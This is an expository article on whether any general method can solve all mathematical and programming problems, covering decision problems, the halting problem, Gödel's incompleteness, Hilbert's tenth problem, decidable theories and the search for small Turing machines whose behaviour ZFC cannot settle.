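# Is there a general method for solving programming and mathematics problems?

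## What would count as a general method

A general method for mathematics would be one fixed procedure that takes any mathematical question and returns the right answer, without requiring ingenuity from whoever or whatever carries it out. A general method for programming would take an exact description of any task and return a program that performs it. The mathematical version is much older. In the seventeenth century, Leibniz hoped for a calculus that people who disagreed could use to calculate who was right. The idea became precise enough to prove or refute only in the 1920s and 1930s, and the logicians around David Hilbert in Göttingen did most of the early work on it.

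One of them, Heinrich Behmann, lectured there on the subject on 10 May 1921. *Heinrich Behmann's 1921 Lecture on the Decision Problem* (Mancosu and Zach, 2015) contains the text and a partial English translation. Behmann observed that a branch of mathematics starts with single problems, each needing its own idea, and in time develops methods that solve a whole class at once, so that solving a cubic equation, for example, becomes a matter of computation. Proofs had never become routine in this way, and each still took a lucky thought. Behmann wanted a procedure that would determine, in finitely many steps of calculation, whether any given mathematical statement is correct. He compared the search for it to the medieval quest for the philosopher's stone, and said that success would turn all of mathematics into "one enormous triviality". He also coined the German name for the problem, *Entscheidungsproblem*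 (decision problem), and remarked in a parenthesis that a machine might one day do the calculating. His own method covered only one modest class of statements, those about the properties of things but not about relations between them.

Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann gave the decision problem its standard form in a 1928 textbook. They asked for a procedure that decides, in finitely many operations, whether a formula of logic is universally valid, meaning true whatever its symbols stand for. For example, "everything either has property F or lacks it" is valid, but "something has property F" is not. This is close to what Behmann wanted, because a procedure for validity would also decide which statements are provable from a finite list of axioms strong enough for the mathematics in question. A theorem follows from the axioms exactly when the formula "if these axioms hold, then this theorem holds"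 is valid. Hilbert and Ackermann called the decision problem "the main problem of mathematical logic" and expected a solution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), they cut the sentence stating that expectation from the 1938 edition because Alonzo Church and Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists.

Other mathematicians had never expected a general method. In a 1928 lecture, published in 1929, G. H. Hardy called it very fortunate that none was in prospect, since with one "our activities as mathematicians would come to an end". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem* recounts that John von Neumann had written something similar in 1927, while admitting that he had no idea how to prove such a method impossible.

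Hardy's inference does not quite follow. Rules that settle every question in finitely many steps would put mathematicians out of work only if the steps could be carried out in a practical amount of time. If the rules took longer than the age of the universe to settle a one-line conjecture, mathematicians would still have plenty to do. Hardy conflated two meanings of "general method", one that eventually settles every question and one that does so in a practical amount of time, and many others have since made the same mistake.

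### Programs, instances and proofs

An *algorithm* is a finite set of exact instructions that a machine can follow without judgment. For example, Euclid's algorithm finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by dividing the larger by the smaller, then repeating with the smaller number and the remainder until the remainder is zero. Starting from 48 and 18, the remainders are 12, 6 and 0, and the answer is 6, the last remainder before zero. A *program* is an algorithm written in a language that a computer can execute, and its *input* is the data for one run, here the pair 48 and 18. Because a program is itself text, it can also be the input of another program.

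A run *halts* if it ends. Euclid's method always halts, since the remainders keep shrinking. Other programs are harder to predict. One example searches for integers x, y and z such that x³ + y³ + z³ = k. It tests every triple with entries between −1 and 1, then every triple between −2 and 2, and so on, until it finds a solution. For k = 3 it halts almost at once, with 1, 1, 1. For k = 4 it runs forever, because a cube leaves remainder 0, 1 or 8 when divided by 9, and no three of those add up to a number with remainder 4. For k = 42 it would eventually halt, but nobody knew this until 2019, when Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found a solution in seventeen-digit numbers. For k = 114 nobody knows whether it halts. *A systematic approach to Diophantine equations* (Grechuk, 2024), a regularly revised list of unsolved cases, still listed this equation as open at the end of October 2026. So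 asking whether a very short program halts can be the same as asking an open question in number theory.

Each value of k gives an *instance*, one particular question. A *problem*, technically, is a whole family of instances, usually infinite. Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, illustrate this with prime numbers: whether 666,889 is prime is an instance, and deciding whether any given number is prime is the problem. Everyday speech uses "problem" for both, which causes confusion. A single yes-or-no instance always has an algorithm that gives the right answer, because either the program that prints "yes" or the program that prints "no" is correct, even if nobody can tell which. Asking whether one algorithm covers every instance makes sense only when there are infinitely many.

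In programming, a *specification* is an exact statement of what a program must do. A specification for sorting might require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, in ascending order. If it required only ascending order, a program that always returned an empty list would meet it. *Verification* means establishing that a given program meets its specification on all inputs, and *program synthesis* means producing a program that meets a given specification. A method that is general for one of these tasks need not be general for the other.

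Mathematics starts from *axioms*, statements that mathematicians accept without proof. A *formal proof* is a list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. For example, let S(x) be the number after x, so that 1 is S(0) and 2 is S(S(0)), and take as axioms x + 0 = x and x + S(y) = S(x + y). Then S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0) + 0) by the second axiom, and S(S(0) + 0) = S(S(0)) by the first, so 1 + 1 = 2. Checking such a proof takes no insight, and a *proof checker* such as the program Lean does it line by line, but the rules do not show how to find one. Behmann compared the rules of logic to those of chess, which show "only what one may do, and not what one should do". His general method was supposed to show what one should do.

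### The Church–Turing thesis

Producing a method is enough to show that one exists, but showing that none exists requires excluding every possible method, including those nobody has thought of yet. That requires an exact account of what a method is. No such account existed in the 1920s, which probably explains why von Neumann could not see how to begin an impossibility proof.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy breaks the informal idea of a mechanical method into four conditions. The method consists of finitely many exact instructions. It produces the result after finitely many steps if followed without error. A person could, at least in principle, carry it out with paper and pencil. The fourth condition, the only vague one, is that the method requires no insight or ingenuity from that person.

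Turing's replacement for this idea was an imaginary machine. It has a tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol, and a finite table of rules. At each step the machine reads one square, and the table fixes which symbol it writes there, whether it moves left or right, and which part of the table applies next. The *Church–Turing thesis* is the claim that a machine of this sort can carry out every mechanical procedure. (Church had put forward a very different-looking definition in the same year, and Turing proved the two equivalent.)

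Turing's 1936 proof shows that no Turing machine can always halt and correctly report whether a given formula of logic is provable. Concluding that no mechanical method can do this requires the thesis. Someone who rejected the thesis could accept the whole proof and still look for a method.

There are good reasons not to reject the Church-Turing thesis, though they fall short of proof. Several exact definitions of mechanical calculation, some of them very different, turned out to pick out the same functions. The logician Georg Kreisel objected that the definitions could agree and still share a systematic error. There is a precedent for this worry. The primitive recursive functions, which logicians introduced in 1923, might have seemed to include everything calculable until Ackermann described a calculable function outside the class in 1928. Turing also gave a more direct argument, based on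 what a person calculating on paper can do in a single step. His student Robin Gandy later extended the analysis to machines that work on any number of symbols at once.

Logicians have derived versions of the thesis from axioms about calculation, but one can still doubt whether those axioms describe calculation correctly. Still, nobody has produced a counterexample in ninety years, and today's AI systems do not appear to be one. They run as programs on digital computers, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts ChatGPT among the systems that implement mechanical methods in this sense.

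Nothing in the thesis concerns speed. A Turing machine that needs a trillion years to reach its answer still counts as having a method.

### Four things people mean

Hilbert's tenth problem is a good example of what people can mean by a general method. It concerns *Diophantine equations*, which set a polynomial with whole-number coefficients equal to zero and allow only whole numbers as solutions. The problem, which Hilbert presented in Paris in 1900, was to find a process that determines, for any such equation and in finitely many operations, whether it has a solution.

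Hilbert was asking for a *decision method*, an algorithm that halts with the right answer on every instance of a problem. A problem that has one is *decidable*. For sums of three cubes, a decision method would have to return "yes" for 3, "no" for 4 and whichever is correct for 114. Hilbert wanted a method that would also do this for every other Diophantine equation. The argument from remainders rules out 4, but it does not settle 114, which leaves remainder 6 when divided by 9, because three cubes can add up to a number with that remainder.

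A *complete search method* is an algorithm that finds a solution whenever one exists but may run forever when none does. The cube-searching program is an example, and trying all combinations in order of size works for any Diophantine equation. Logicians call a problem *semidecidable* if some algorithm confirms every "yes" instance in this way. If the program has run on 114 for a year without finding a solution, one may turn up tomorrow or there may be none, and running the program longer is not guaranteed to settle which.

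A *feasible method* is one whose running time stays practical as the instances grow. Computer scientists usually take this to mean polynomial time, such as n² or n³ steps for an input of n digits, rather than 2ⁿ. The equation ax + by = c has a whole-number solution exactly when the greatest common divisor of a and b divides c. Euclid's method finds that divisor in at most five hundred divisions even when a and b have a hundred digits each, so the decision method is feasible here.

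The slightly different equation ax² + by = c, with a, b and c positive, also has a decision method for solutions in positive whole numbers. Because x cannot be larger than the square root of c/a, trying every candidate in turn is certain to end with the right answer. But if c has a hundred digits and a is small, there are up to 10⁵⁰ candidates, and a computer that tested a trillion of them every second would need on the order of 10³⁰ years. The truth-table test in elementary logic, which checks a formula under every combination of true and false, also always works in principle, but the table doubles in length with each new variable.

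Finally, a *usually successful method* solves many of the problems that people pose but is not guaranteed to solve any particular one. For example, Grechuk (2021), in *Diophantine equations*, ordered all Diophantine equations by size, which is calculated by replacing each variable with 2, making every coefficient positive and adding up. The equation x³ + y³ + z³ = 3 has size 8 + 8 + 8 + 3 = 27. Apart from renaming the variables, only finitely many equations have any given size, so it makes sense to start with the smallest. Grechuk combined a computer-aided procedure with human reasoning to settle whether a solution exists for every equation of size below 31, and for all but one of size 31. By the end of October 2026, the smallest open cases were three equations of size 34, one of which is x³ − y² + y²z² + 6 = 0.

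Grechuk's mixture of techniques solved all the small cases, but that doesn't guarantee it will solve the next equation on the list. The success rate also depends on which equations are counted. Small equations in this ordering are not a random sample of the equations that number theorists care about, and saying that a method "usually works" means little without specifying the set of problems. Even so, a mathematician with an equation to solve might well prefer Grechuk's techniques to a decision method that takes 10³⁰ years.

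People who argue about general methods often have different meanings in mind. One person may cite the 1936 result, which is about decision methods, while another cites a list of solved problems, which is evidence for a method that usually succeeds. Adding to the list would not count against the theorem, because the theorem does not rule out a method that usually succeeds.

Dean and Naibo argue that settling open questions by finding proofs will remain inherently difficult for computers, for essentially the same reason that it is difficult for people. They measure difficulty by the general problem of deciding, for any statement, whether it follows from the axioms. In a later account for a mathematician's blog, *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)*, they grant that mathematicians in practice face particular statements, and that enough automated successes might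 convince people that the cases they care about are within reach, however hard the general problem is. This is a large concession, because their argument applies to the questions mathematicians work on only if those questions inherit the difficulty of the general problem. Some may, but a theorem about infinitely many instances does not show which ones, and finding out is at least partly an empirical matter.

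## Why no algorithm settles every mathematical question

The simplest route to the results of 1936 is through the *halting problem*, which is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the run will ever end. This problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve it in every case. A decision method for Hilbert and Ackermann's problem could also be used to decide halting, so that method cannot exist either.

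### The tester and its opposite

Suppose that someone has written a tester. This is a program H that takes the text of any program p and any input x, and always halts with the right answer: "halts" if p halts on x, and "runs forever" if it does not. It is then easy to write another program, q, which contains H and takes the text of a program p as its input:

1. Run H to find out whether p halts when its input is its own text.
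2. If H returns "halts", go into an endless loop.
3. If H returns "runs forever", stop.

Now run q on its own text. In step 1, H returns a verdict on this very run. If the verdict is "halts", q goes into the endless loop, so the verdict was wrong. If the verdict is "runs forever", q stops, so the verdict was wrong again. But H was supposed to be right about every program, so there is no such H. (There is nothing improper about giving a program its own text. Compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, often compile themselves.)

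This argument is usually credited to Turing, but Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, point out that it does not appear in his 1936 paper, *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*. Turing's machines are meant to print digits forever rather than stop, and the paper's main result is that no machine can determine which ones do. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument about stopping in 1952, and Martin Davis named the halting problem in 1958. Turing mentioned a proof in which a machine reverses digits and called it perfectly sound, but he worried that it would leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong". He preferred a proof in which a machine copies one digit from each suitable machine in turn. When it reaches its own description, its instructions amount to "print the digit that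 you are about to print", and it gets stuck.

In 1953, Turing gave the computer scientist Christopher Strachey a proof in a railway carriage, and Strachey promptly forgot it. For years he suspected that the proof must be complicated, but the version he published is only a few lines long (Strachey, 1965).

Scientific American's *Why is Turing's halting problem unsolvable?* presents a proof about the length of programs, which readers who still suspect a mistake may prefer. Suppose again that H exists, and let P be a program that contains it and is N bits long. P uses H to find out which programs of up to 100N bits halt, runs those, and prints the smallest positive integer that none of them prints. So no program of up to 100N bits prints that integer. But P, which is only N bits long, does print it, so H cannot exist.

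### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that H is a program, since only a program can be put inside q. The Church–Turing thesis extends the conclusion from programs to every mechanical method.

A few people reject the proof anyway. The computer scientist Eric Hehner has done so since 1986, and *History of my Problems with the Halting Problem* (2013) describes the angry reactions of colleagues. One such objection is that the proof excludes only testers written in the same language as the programs they test. The proof does directly exclude only those testers, but a tester in another language could be translated into the first one and put inside q. If no translation were possible, the other language would express a procedure that no Turing machine can carry out, and the Church–Turing thesis would be false. The steps of the proof are not really in doubt. Boyer and Moore had a computer program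 check them in *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem* (1982), after supplying some of the definitions and intermediate results themselves.

The proof also assumes that H always halts. A program can run p on x and return "halts" if the run ends. This program never gives a wrong answer, but the theorem does not exclude it because it returns nothing if the run never ends. The halting problem is therefore semidecidable.

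H must also be right every time, and for any given tester, the proof identifies a case where it fails. Suppose a tester runs p for a million steps, then returns "halts" if p has stopped and "runs forever" if it has not. If q is built around this tester and run on its own text, step 1 alone takes more than a million steps, because the tester has to simulate that many. The simulated q is therefore still in step 1 when the tester reaches its limit and returns "runs forever". The real q then stops, so the tester's answer is wrong. A tester with a limit of a billion steps fails in the same way on the q built around it.

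Finally, the proof assumes unlimited memory, since q needs room for whatever work H does on the text of q.

Some endless runs are easy to recognize. Hamkins and Nenu note that if a program returns to exactly the same state, memory included, an observer can tell that it will repeat forever. The hard cases are runs that neither end nor repeat. For example, the search for three cubes that add up to 4 never repeats a state, because the numbers it tests keep growing. An argument about remainders proves that this search never ends, but no algorithm can find such a proof for every endless run.

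### From programs to formulas

Hilbert and Ackermann had asked about formulas of *first-order logic*, which are built from "and", "or", "not", "for every thing" and "there is a thing", together with symbols for properties and relations. Turing used such a formula to describe how a machine runs, in order to show that no algorithm decides which formulas are provable.

For any machine M and its input, one sentence describes the tape and the machine at time 0. Each rule in the machine's table becomes another sentence, such as "if the machine is in state 3 and reads a 0, then at the next moment that square holds a 1, the machine is in state 5 and one square to the right, and the other squares are unchanged". A few more sentences fix the order of the moments and the squares. F is the formula "if all these sentences are true, then M stops at some moment".

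If M halts after twelve steps, then applying the rule sentences twelve times to the description of time 0 proves F. If M never halts, F is false when its symbols stand for M's actual run, because the descriptions are then true but M does not halt. A provable formula is true whatever its symbols stand for, so in this case F has no proof. F is therefore provable exactly when M halts. An algorithm that decided provability could decide whether any program halts by checking whether the formula F for that program is provable.

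Turing's own formula states that the machine prints a 0 at some point, while textbooks such as *The Undecidability of First-Order Logic* (Burgess, 2012) encode halting directly. The difference matters little, since anyone can alter a program to print a special symbol just before it stops.

Church had reached the same conclusion shortly before Turing. Both wrote about provability, whereas Hilbert and Ackermann had emphasized validity. But Gödel's 1929 doctoral dissertation had already shown that every valid formula of first-order logic has a proof, so an algorithm that decided either property would also decide the other.

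### Searching through every proof

There is still a general method for finding proofs. A formal proof is a finite text in a finite alphabet, so a program can go through all texts in order of length and run a proof checker on each. If a formula has a proof, the program will eventually find it. Turing described a machine of this kind in 1936. It treats a proof as a series of choices between two options, so that a string of 0s and 1s determines the whole proof, and the machine carries out "proof 1, proof 2, proof 3" and so on.

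Provability is therefore semidecidable, and the method is a complete search method. Like the search for cubes, it gives no way to know when to give up. If no text of up to a million symbols proves a formula, the formula may be unprovable, or its shortest proof may be longer.

Suppose an algorithm could calculate, from the length of a formula, an upper limit on the number of symbols in its shortest proof, if it has one. A program could then check every text up to that length and stop, which would decide whether the formula is provable. Since no algorithm can decide this for every formula, no algorithm can calculate such a limit. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* makes the same point about proofs that programs halt: the length of proof required grows faster, as a function of the program's length, than any function an algorithm can calculate.

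If an automated prover keeps producing the same kind of line, it may never reach a proof. Watching for such patterns can work for some formulas, just as an observer can recognize that some programs will run forever. Lampert and Nakano (2024), in *Explaining the undecidability of first-order logic*, observe that by Turing's theorem no scheme of this sort can work for all formulas.

There is also no algorithm that can identify every unprovable formula as unprovable. *Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2023) uses the fact that if one algorithm confirms every "yes" instance of a problem and another confirms every "no" instance, running the two side by side decides the problem. Listing proofs confirms every provable formula. If another algorithm confirmed every unprovable one, provability would be decidable, which it is not.

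### Incompleteness

Proof listing also connects the halting problem to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Call a set of axioms *sound* if everything provable from it is true. Suppose some sound set of axioms, with proofs that a program can check, settled every halting question. Then for any program p and input x, there would be a proof either that p halts on x or that it never does. A program could list all proofs until it found one of these. It would always find one, and soundness guarantees that the answer would be right. This program would be the tester H, which does not exist. So every sound set of axioms whose proofs a program can check leaves some halting question open.

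The run of p on x must never end. If it ended, a record of its steps would prove that it did, provided the axioms are strong enough to prove each step of a calculation. So "p never halts on x" is true but has no proof from these axioms.

*Incompleteness Ex Machina* (Oberhoff, 2019) constructs a specific statement of this kind. It uses a program S that takes the text of a program A, searches all proofs for a proof that A never halts on its own text, and stops if it finds one. When S runs on its own text, it is searching for a proof that this same run never ends. If such a proof existed, S would find it and stop, and the axioms would have proved something false. Sound axioms prove nothing false, so there is no such proof and the search goes on forever. The statement "S never halts on its own text" is therefore true but unprovable. Its negation is false, so sound axioms do not prove that either.

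Gödel's theorem of 1931 requires less than soundness, and in 1936 J. Barkley Rosser reduced the requirement further, to *consistency*, which means that no statement can be proved together with its negation. Consistent axioms can still prove falsehoods. In Oberhoff's programming version of Rosser's proof, the program also searches for a proof that the run halts, and loops forever if it finds that proof first. Whichever proof it found first, the program would do the opposite of what was proved. Tracing the run up to that point would give a proof of this from the same axioms, so the axioms would be inconsistent.

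Gödel's own proof was much more laborious, mainly because there were no programming languages yet, so he had to express the checking of proofs in terms of whole numbers. The proof needs little arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* gives the usual minimum as Robinson arithmetic, which has only seven axioms.

Adding the unprovable statement as a new axiom settles that statement, but the enlarged system is still sound and a program can still check its proofs, so the same argument yields another unprovable statement. The argument also applies if a program keeps generating new axioms forever, because the axioms together form one larger system whose proofs another program can list.

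Logicians also use "undecidable" in a different sense, for a single statement that a given set of axioms neither proves nor refutes. The best-known example is the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. The standard axioms of set theory do not settle it, but mathematicians can add axioms that prove it or axioms that refute it. In *What Do Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?* (Wolchover, 2026), the logician Rachael Alvir explains that Gödel stressed that the statements in his 1931 paper were undecidable only relative to one system. Gödel thought that every well-formulated question might have an answer somewhere in an endless series of stronger systems.

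So Quanta Magazine (2025) goes too far in concluding that some mathematics "can simply never be known". The theorem shows that no one system answers everything, but it does not produce a question that every acceptable system leaves open. Even if Gödel was right about the endless series, though, it would give a general method only if an algorithm could find the right system for each question. (Whether human minds can do something here that no algorithm can is a separate dispute.)

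### An undecidable family of equations

Hilbert's tenth problem may seem less artificial to a number theorist than the earlier examples about programs and proofs. The mathematician Bjorn Poonen recounts that in 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, completed a proof that no algorithm decides which Diophantine equations have solutions.

For any program and input, the proof constructs a Diophantine equation that has a solution exactly when the program halts on that input. The construction is long, but the conclusion follows immediately from it, because an algorithm that could tell whether each Diophantine equation has a solution would also solve the halting problem.

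One sentence in this family is "there are whole numbers x, y and z with x³ + y³ + z³ = 114". The theorem shows that no algorithm settles every sentence in the family, but it does not show that this one is hard to settle.

Incompleteness follows here too. If a Diophantine equation has a solution, substituting the numbers proves it. If sound axioms also proved the unsolvability of every equation without a solution, a program could decide any equation by trying numbers and listing proofs in parallel. No program can decide them all, so for any sound axioms there is a Diophantine equation without a solution that the axioms do not prove unsolvable.

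Mathematicians have since found the same undecidability in many number systems besides the whole numbers. *Hilbert's tenth problem for finitely generated rings* (2026) describes a proof that covers every infinite number system built from finitely many elements by adding and multiplying. One example is the system of numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1.

### Theories with a decision method

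Without multiplication, arithmetic becomes decidable. *Presburger arithmetic* concerns the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, with addition only. Lecture notes from Harvey Mudd College give its axioms as four simple rules about 0, 1 and addition, plus a form of induction. Mojżesz Presburger published a decision method for it in 1929. For example, its language can express "every number greater than 7 is a sum of 3s and 5s" by writing "three times a" as a + a + a. The sentence is true because 8, 9 and 10 are such sums, and adding 3s to them gives all the rest.

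The method removes the phrases "there is" and "for every" one at a time. For example, "there is a y such that x = y + y" means the same as "x is even", which no longer mentions y. Removing all the variables leaves a statement about particular numbers, such as "7 is even", which can be checked by calculation.

Presburger's axioms are also complete, meaning they prove or refute every sentence in the language. *Foundations* (2020) points out that any complete theory is decidable if an algorithm can recognize its axioms. The method is again to search through all proofs, this time for a proof of the sentence or its negation. One of the two must exist, so the search always ends.

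Whether a theory of arithmetic is decidable depends more on what its language can express than on how strong its axioms are. Presburger arithmetic is decidable because it has only addition, which is not enough to describe an arbitrary program's run. Robinson arithmetic has no induction, yet it is undecidable because it has both addition and multiplication of whole numbers, which together can describe the running of any program.

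Over the real numbers, however, allowing multiplication does not rule out a decision method. Alfred Tarski found one for sentences about real numbers that use addition, multiplication and order. For example, it can decide whether "for every b and c, there is an x such that x² + bx + c = 0" is true. The method replaces "there is an x such that x² + bx + c = 0" with the condition b² ≥ 4c, familiar from school algebra. This condition fails when b is 0 and c is 1, so the sentence is false. The same method decides much of Euclidean geometry, using coordinates to turn geometric statements into statements about real numbers.

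The real numbers are easier than the whole numbers they contain because Tarski's language has no way to pick out the whole numbers, so it cannot express Hilbert's tenth problem. Over the real numbers, x³ + y³ + z³ = 114 is trivial to solve by setting x to the cube root of 114 and y and z to 0.

Turing drew a similar lesson in a letter of about 1940, arguing that different machines could capture different amounts of mathematical truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this became the mainstream view. Computer scientists work on many smaller decision problems instead of a single one for all of mathematics, which is unsolvable. The smaller problems are often solvable, though sometimes only with enormous running times.

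### Computers with finite memory

The halting proof requires unlimited memory, which no real computer has. Turing acknowledged this requirement in a 1947 lecture, which *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* quotes: "It was essential in these theoretical arguments that the memory should be infinite".

This objection is correct about real machines. Suppose a machine has n bits of storage, including whatever records its place in the program, and receives no outside input during the run. It has at most 2ⁿ possible states, and each state determines the next, so if it ever returns to an earlier state, it will repeat the same steps forever. A machine with three bits has eight possible states, so if it has not halted after eight steps, it has been in some state twice and will never halt. For any n, we can find out whether the machine ever halts by running it for 2ⁿ steps. The halting problem is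 therefore decidable for machines with a stated, finite amount of memory.

An algorithm can also decide whether a program halts within a time limit. To find out whether it halts within a year, "you just run it for a year" (*A Century of Controversy over the Foundations of Mathematics*).

The contradiction disappears because the tester no longer fits inside q. A tester that counts up to 2ⁿ steps needs about n bits for the count and another n bits to keep track of the machine. A cleverer design might need less, but if a correct tester for all n-bit machines fitted into an n-bit machine with a little room to spare, someone could build q around it and the contradiction would return. So a tester needs at least about as much memory as the machines it tests. Similarly, according to Scientific American, no program much shorter than N bits can solve the halting problem for all programs of up to N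 bits.

None of this helps with questions about all whole numbers. On a laptop, the search for three cubes that add up to 114 will eventually either succeed or reach numbers too large to store. A halting test for the laptop would show which happens, and so whether there is a solution small enough to fit, but not whether there is a solution at all. Adding memory extends the range of the search, but a solution may still lie beyond it.

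## One program on one input, and all programs on all inputs

In 1742 Christian Goldbach conjectured that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. For example, 20 is 3 + 17. A short program can search for a counterexample by trying every pair of smaller primes for each even number from 4 upward. It halts if it finds an even number that is not the sum of any pair, so it halts if and only if the conjecture is false.

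One way to measure the length of a Turing machine is to count its *states*, the numbered parts of its table of rules. In 2016, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson announced in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* that Adam Yedidia, an MIT student, had built a machine for the Goldbach search with 4,888 states. Leng (2024) used the proof checker Lean to verify one with 25 states, and nobody knows whether it halts.

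Still, as with any single yes-or-no question, some algorithm correctly answers whether a given program halts on a given input. That algorithm is either the program that always prints "halts" or the one that always prints "runs forever".

### The order of the quantifiers

This does not conflict with the halting theorem, as a comparison of two statements shows:

- For every program p and input x, there is an algorithm A that correctly reports whether p halts on x. (In symbols, this begins ∀(p, x) ∃A.)
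- There is an algorithm A that, for every program p and input x, correctly reports whether p halts on x. (This begins ∃A ∀(p, x).)

The statement that starts with "for every program" is trivially true, because A can be whichever of the two fixed-answer programs is right. The statement that starts with "there is an algorithm" is false, because it requires the same A to work for every p and x. Similarly, the fact that everyone has a mother doesn't mean that one person is the mother of everyone.

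Even if each instance has its own algorithm, there may be no single algorithm that solves them all. For a finite list of instances there is one, since a program can contain a table of the right answers. But a table for all programs would be infinitely long, and an algorithm has only finitely many instructions.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that, because no single algorithm settles every instance, there must be some instance that no algorithm settles. People often make this mistake about busy beaver numbers. The *busy beaver number* for n states, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, is the largest number of steps that an n-state, two-symbol machine can take from a blank tape before halting. No algorithm computes it for every n. If one did, we could find out whether any such machine halts by running it for that many steps, because a machine still running after that would never stop.

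Each busy beaver number is still computable, because it is a particular whole number and some program prints it. In a Physics Forums thread, *The Smallest Non-Computable Busy Beaver Number*, one poster concluded that the 7,918th was not computable and suspected that the fifth might not be either. Another poster replied that the actual result was that the standard axioms of set theory cannot prove the value of the 7,918th number.

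### Existence, identification and proof

Goldbach's conjecture is decidable because one of two programs, one that always outputs "yes" and one that always outputs "no", is right about it. This may seem like a trick, since it doesn't tell us which program is right. For any single program, an algorithm with the right answer exists, but there is no guarantee that anyone can identify it or that the answer can be proved from a given set of axioms.

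For Goldbach's conjecture, nobody can yet identify the right algorithm. If the conjecture is false, there is a proof that it is false, because a counterexample can be checked by calculation. If it is true, the usual axioms may or may not prove it. A proof that the usual axioms cannot settle the conjecture would therefore also prove it true, since a counterexample would have settled it.

A slightly different search tries to write each even number greater than 2 as the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repetitions, and stops if it finds an exception. For example, 20 = 8 + 12 qualifies, because 8 is 2 × 2 × 2 and 12 is 2 × 2 × 3. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved that every even number greater than 2 is such a sum, so this search runs forever. The proof does not carry over to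 Goldbach's conjecture, because the two numbers need not be prime.

An unknown answer can also become known. Aaronson's *Three announcements* reports that he, Yuri Matiyasevich and Stefan O'Rear produced a 744-state machine in 2016 that halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of primes, is false. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the hypothesis made with Anthropic's AI model Claude. Two organizations that work on Lean endorsed the proof the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). So the machine runs forever. The program that prints "runs forever" already gave the correct answer in 2016, but nobody could have known that then.

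A machine-checked proof answers a question only if it proves the intended statement. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) wrote a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture in Lean, replacing equality with a subtraction that rounds negative results up to zero. As a result, the primes 3 and 3 counted as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards. All six checking programs correctly accepted the proof, but the statement it proved was not Goldbach's conjecture.

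### Machines that ZFC cannot settle

Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC) is the standard set of axioms for mathematics. A program can list all proofs from ZFC and stop if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. This program halts exactly when ZFC is inconsistent.

Again, one of the two fixed-answer programs is right. Most mathematicians would choose "runs forever", because decades of work with ZFC have produced no contradiction. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that if ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that this program runs forever. If ZFC is sound, it also cannot prove that the program halts.

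*Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* goes too far when it concludes from such programs that "mathematics is not powerful enough to ever prove the behavior of this program". ZFC is not the whole of mathematics, and the proof is immediate if we add the axiom "ZFC is consistent". Set theorists also study axioms about very large infinite sets for other reasons, and many of these imply that ZFC is consistent. Still, a proof from stronger axioms will not reassure anyone who doubts ZFC, since they have even more reason to doubt those axioms.

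A stronger theory also leaves some programs unsettled. In February 2026 Matthew House built a 493-state machine whose behavior remains unsettled even when one of these axioms about large sets is added to ZFC, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*.

Several people have tried to find the smallest Turing machine whose behavior ZFC cannot settle. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) presented one with 7,910 states. It did not search for a contradiction in ZFC directly, and it relied on a result by the logician Harvey Friedman that has no published proof. Within weeks, O'Rear had built machines with 1,919 and then 748 states that search ZFC's proofs directly. By August 2025, Andrew Wade had reduced the number of states to 432.

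On 5 September 2026 a Mastodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), wished that AI companies would spend heavily on shrinking the machine further. BusyBeaverWiki lists new records the next month, with 335 states on 11 October, then 254, 230 and finally 215 on 21 October, which Vladimir Reshetnikov found. ChatGPT helped find the 254- and 230-state machines, and Claude helped write computer-checkable proofs for the last three.

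Much of the saving comes from replacing ZFC with a theory that is easier to write down but consistent exactly when ZFC is. theHigherGeometer (2026) noted that the theory behind the 230-state machine seems to need just one pattern of axiom. A 192-state machine followed in November, but it searches for a contradiction in New Foundations, another set theory (theHigherGeometer, 2026). It does not beat the record, because ZFC is much stronger than New Foundations and can prove that this machine never halts.

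These records show how short a program can be when ZFC can't settle whether it halts. Some algorithm still answers correctly for each of these programs. If ZFC is consistent, an algorithm that just prints "runs forever" is right for both the 748-state and 215-state machines.

### Five states, one machine at a time

ZFC is enough for every machine with up to five states. In 1963 Radó called even the four-state case "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady published a proof in 1983 that the answer for four states is 107 steps. In 1990 he predicted that nobody would ever prove the fifth value to be 47,176,870, but a group of mostly amateur researchers, working together online, proved this in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how they did it.

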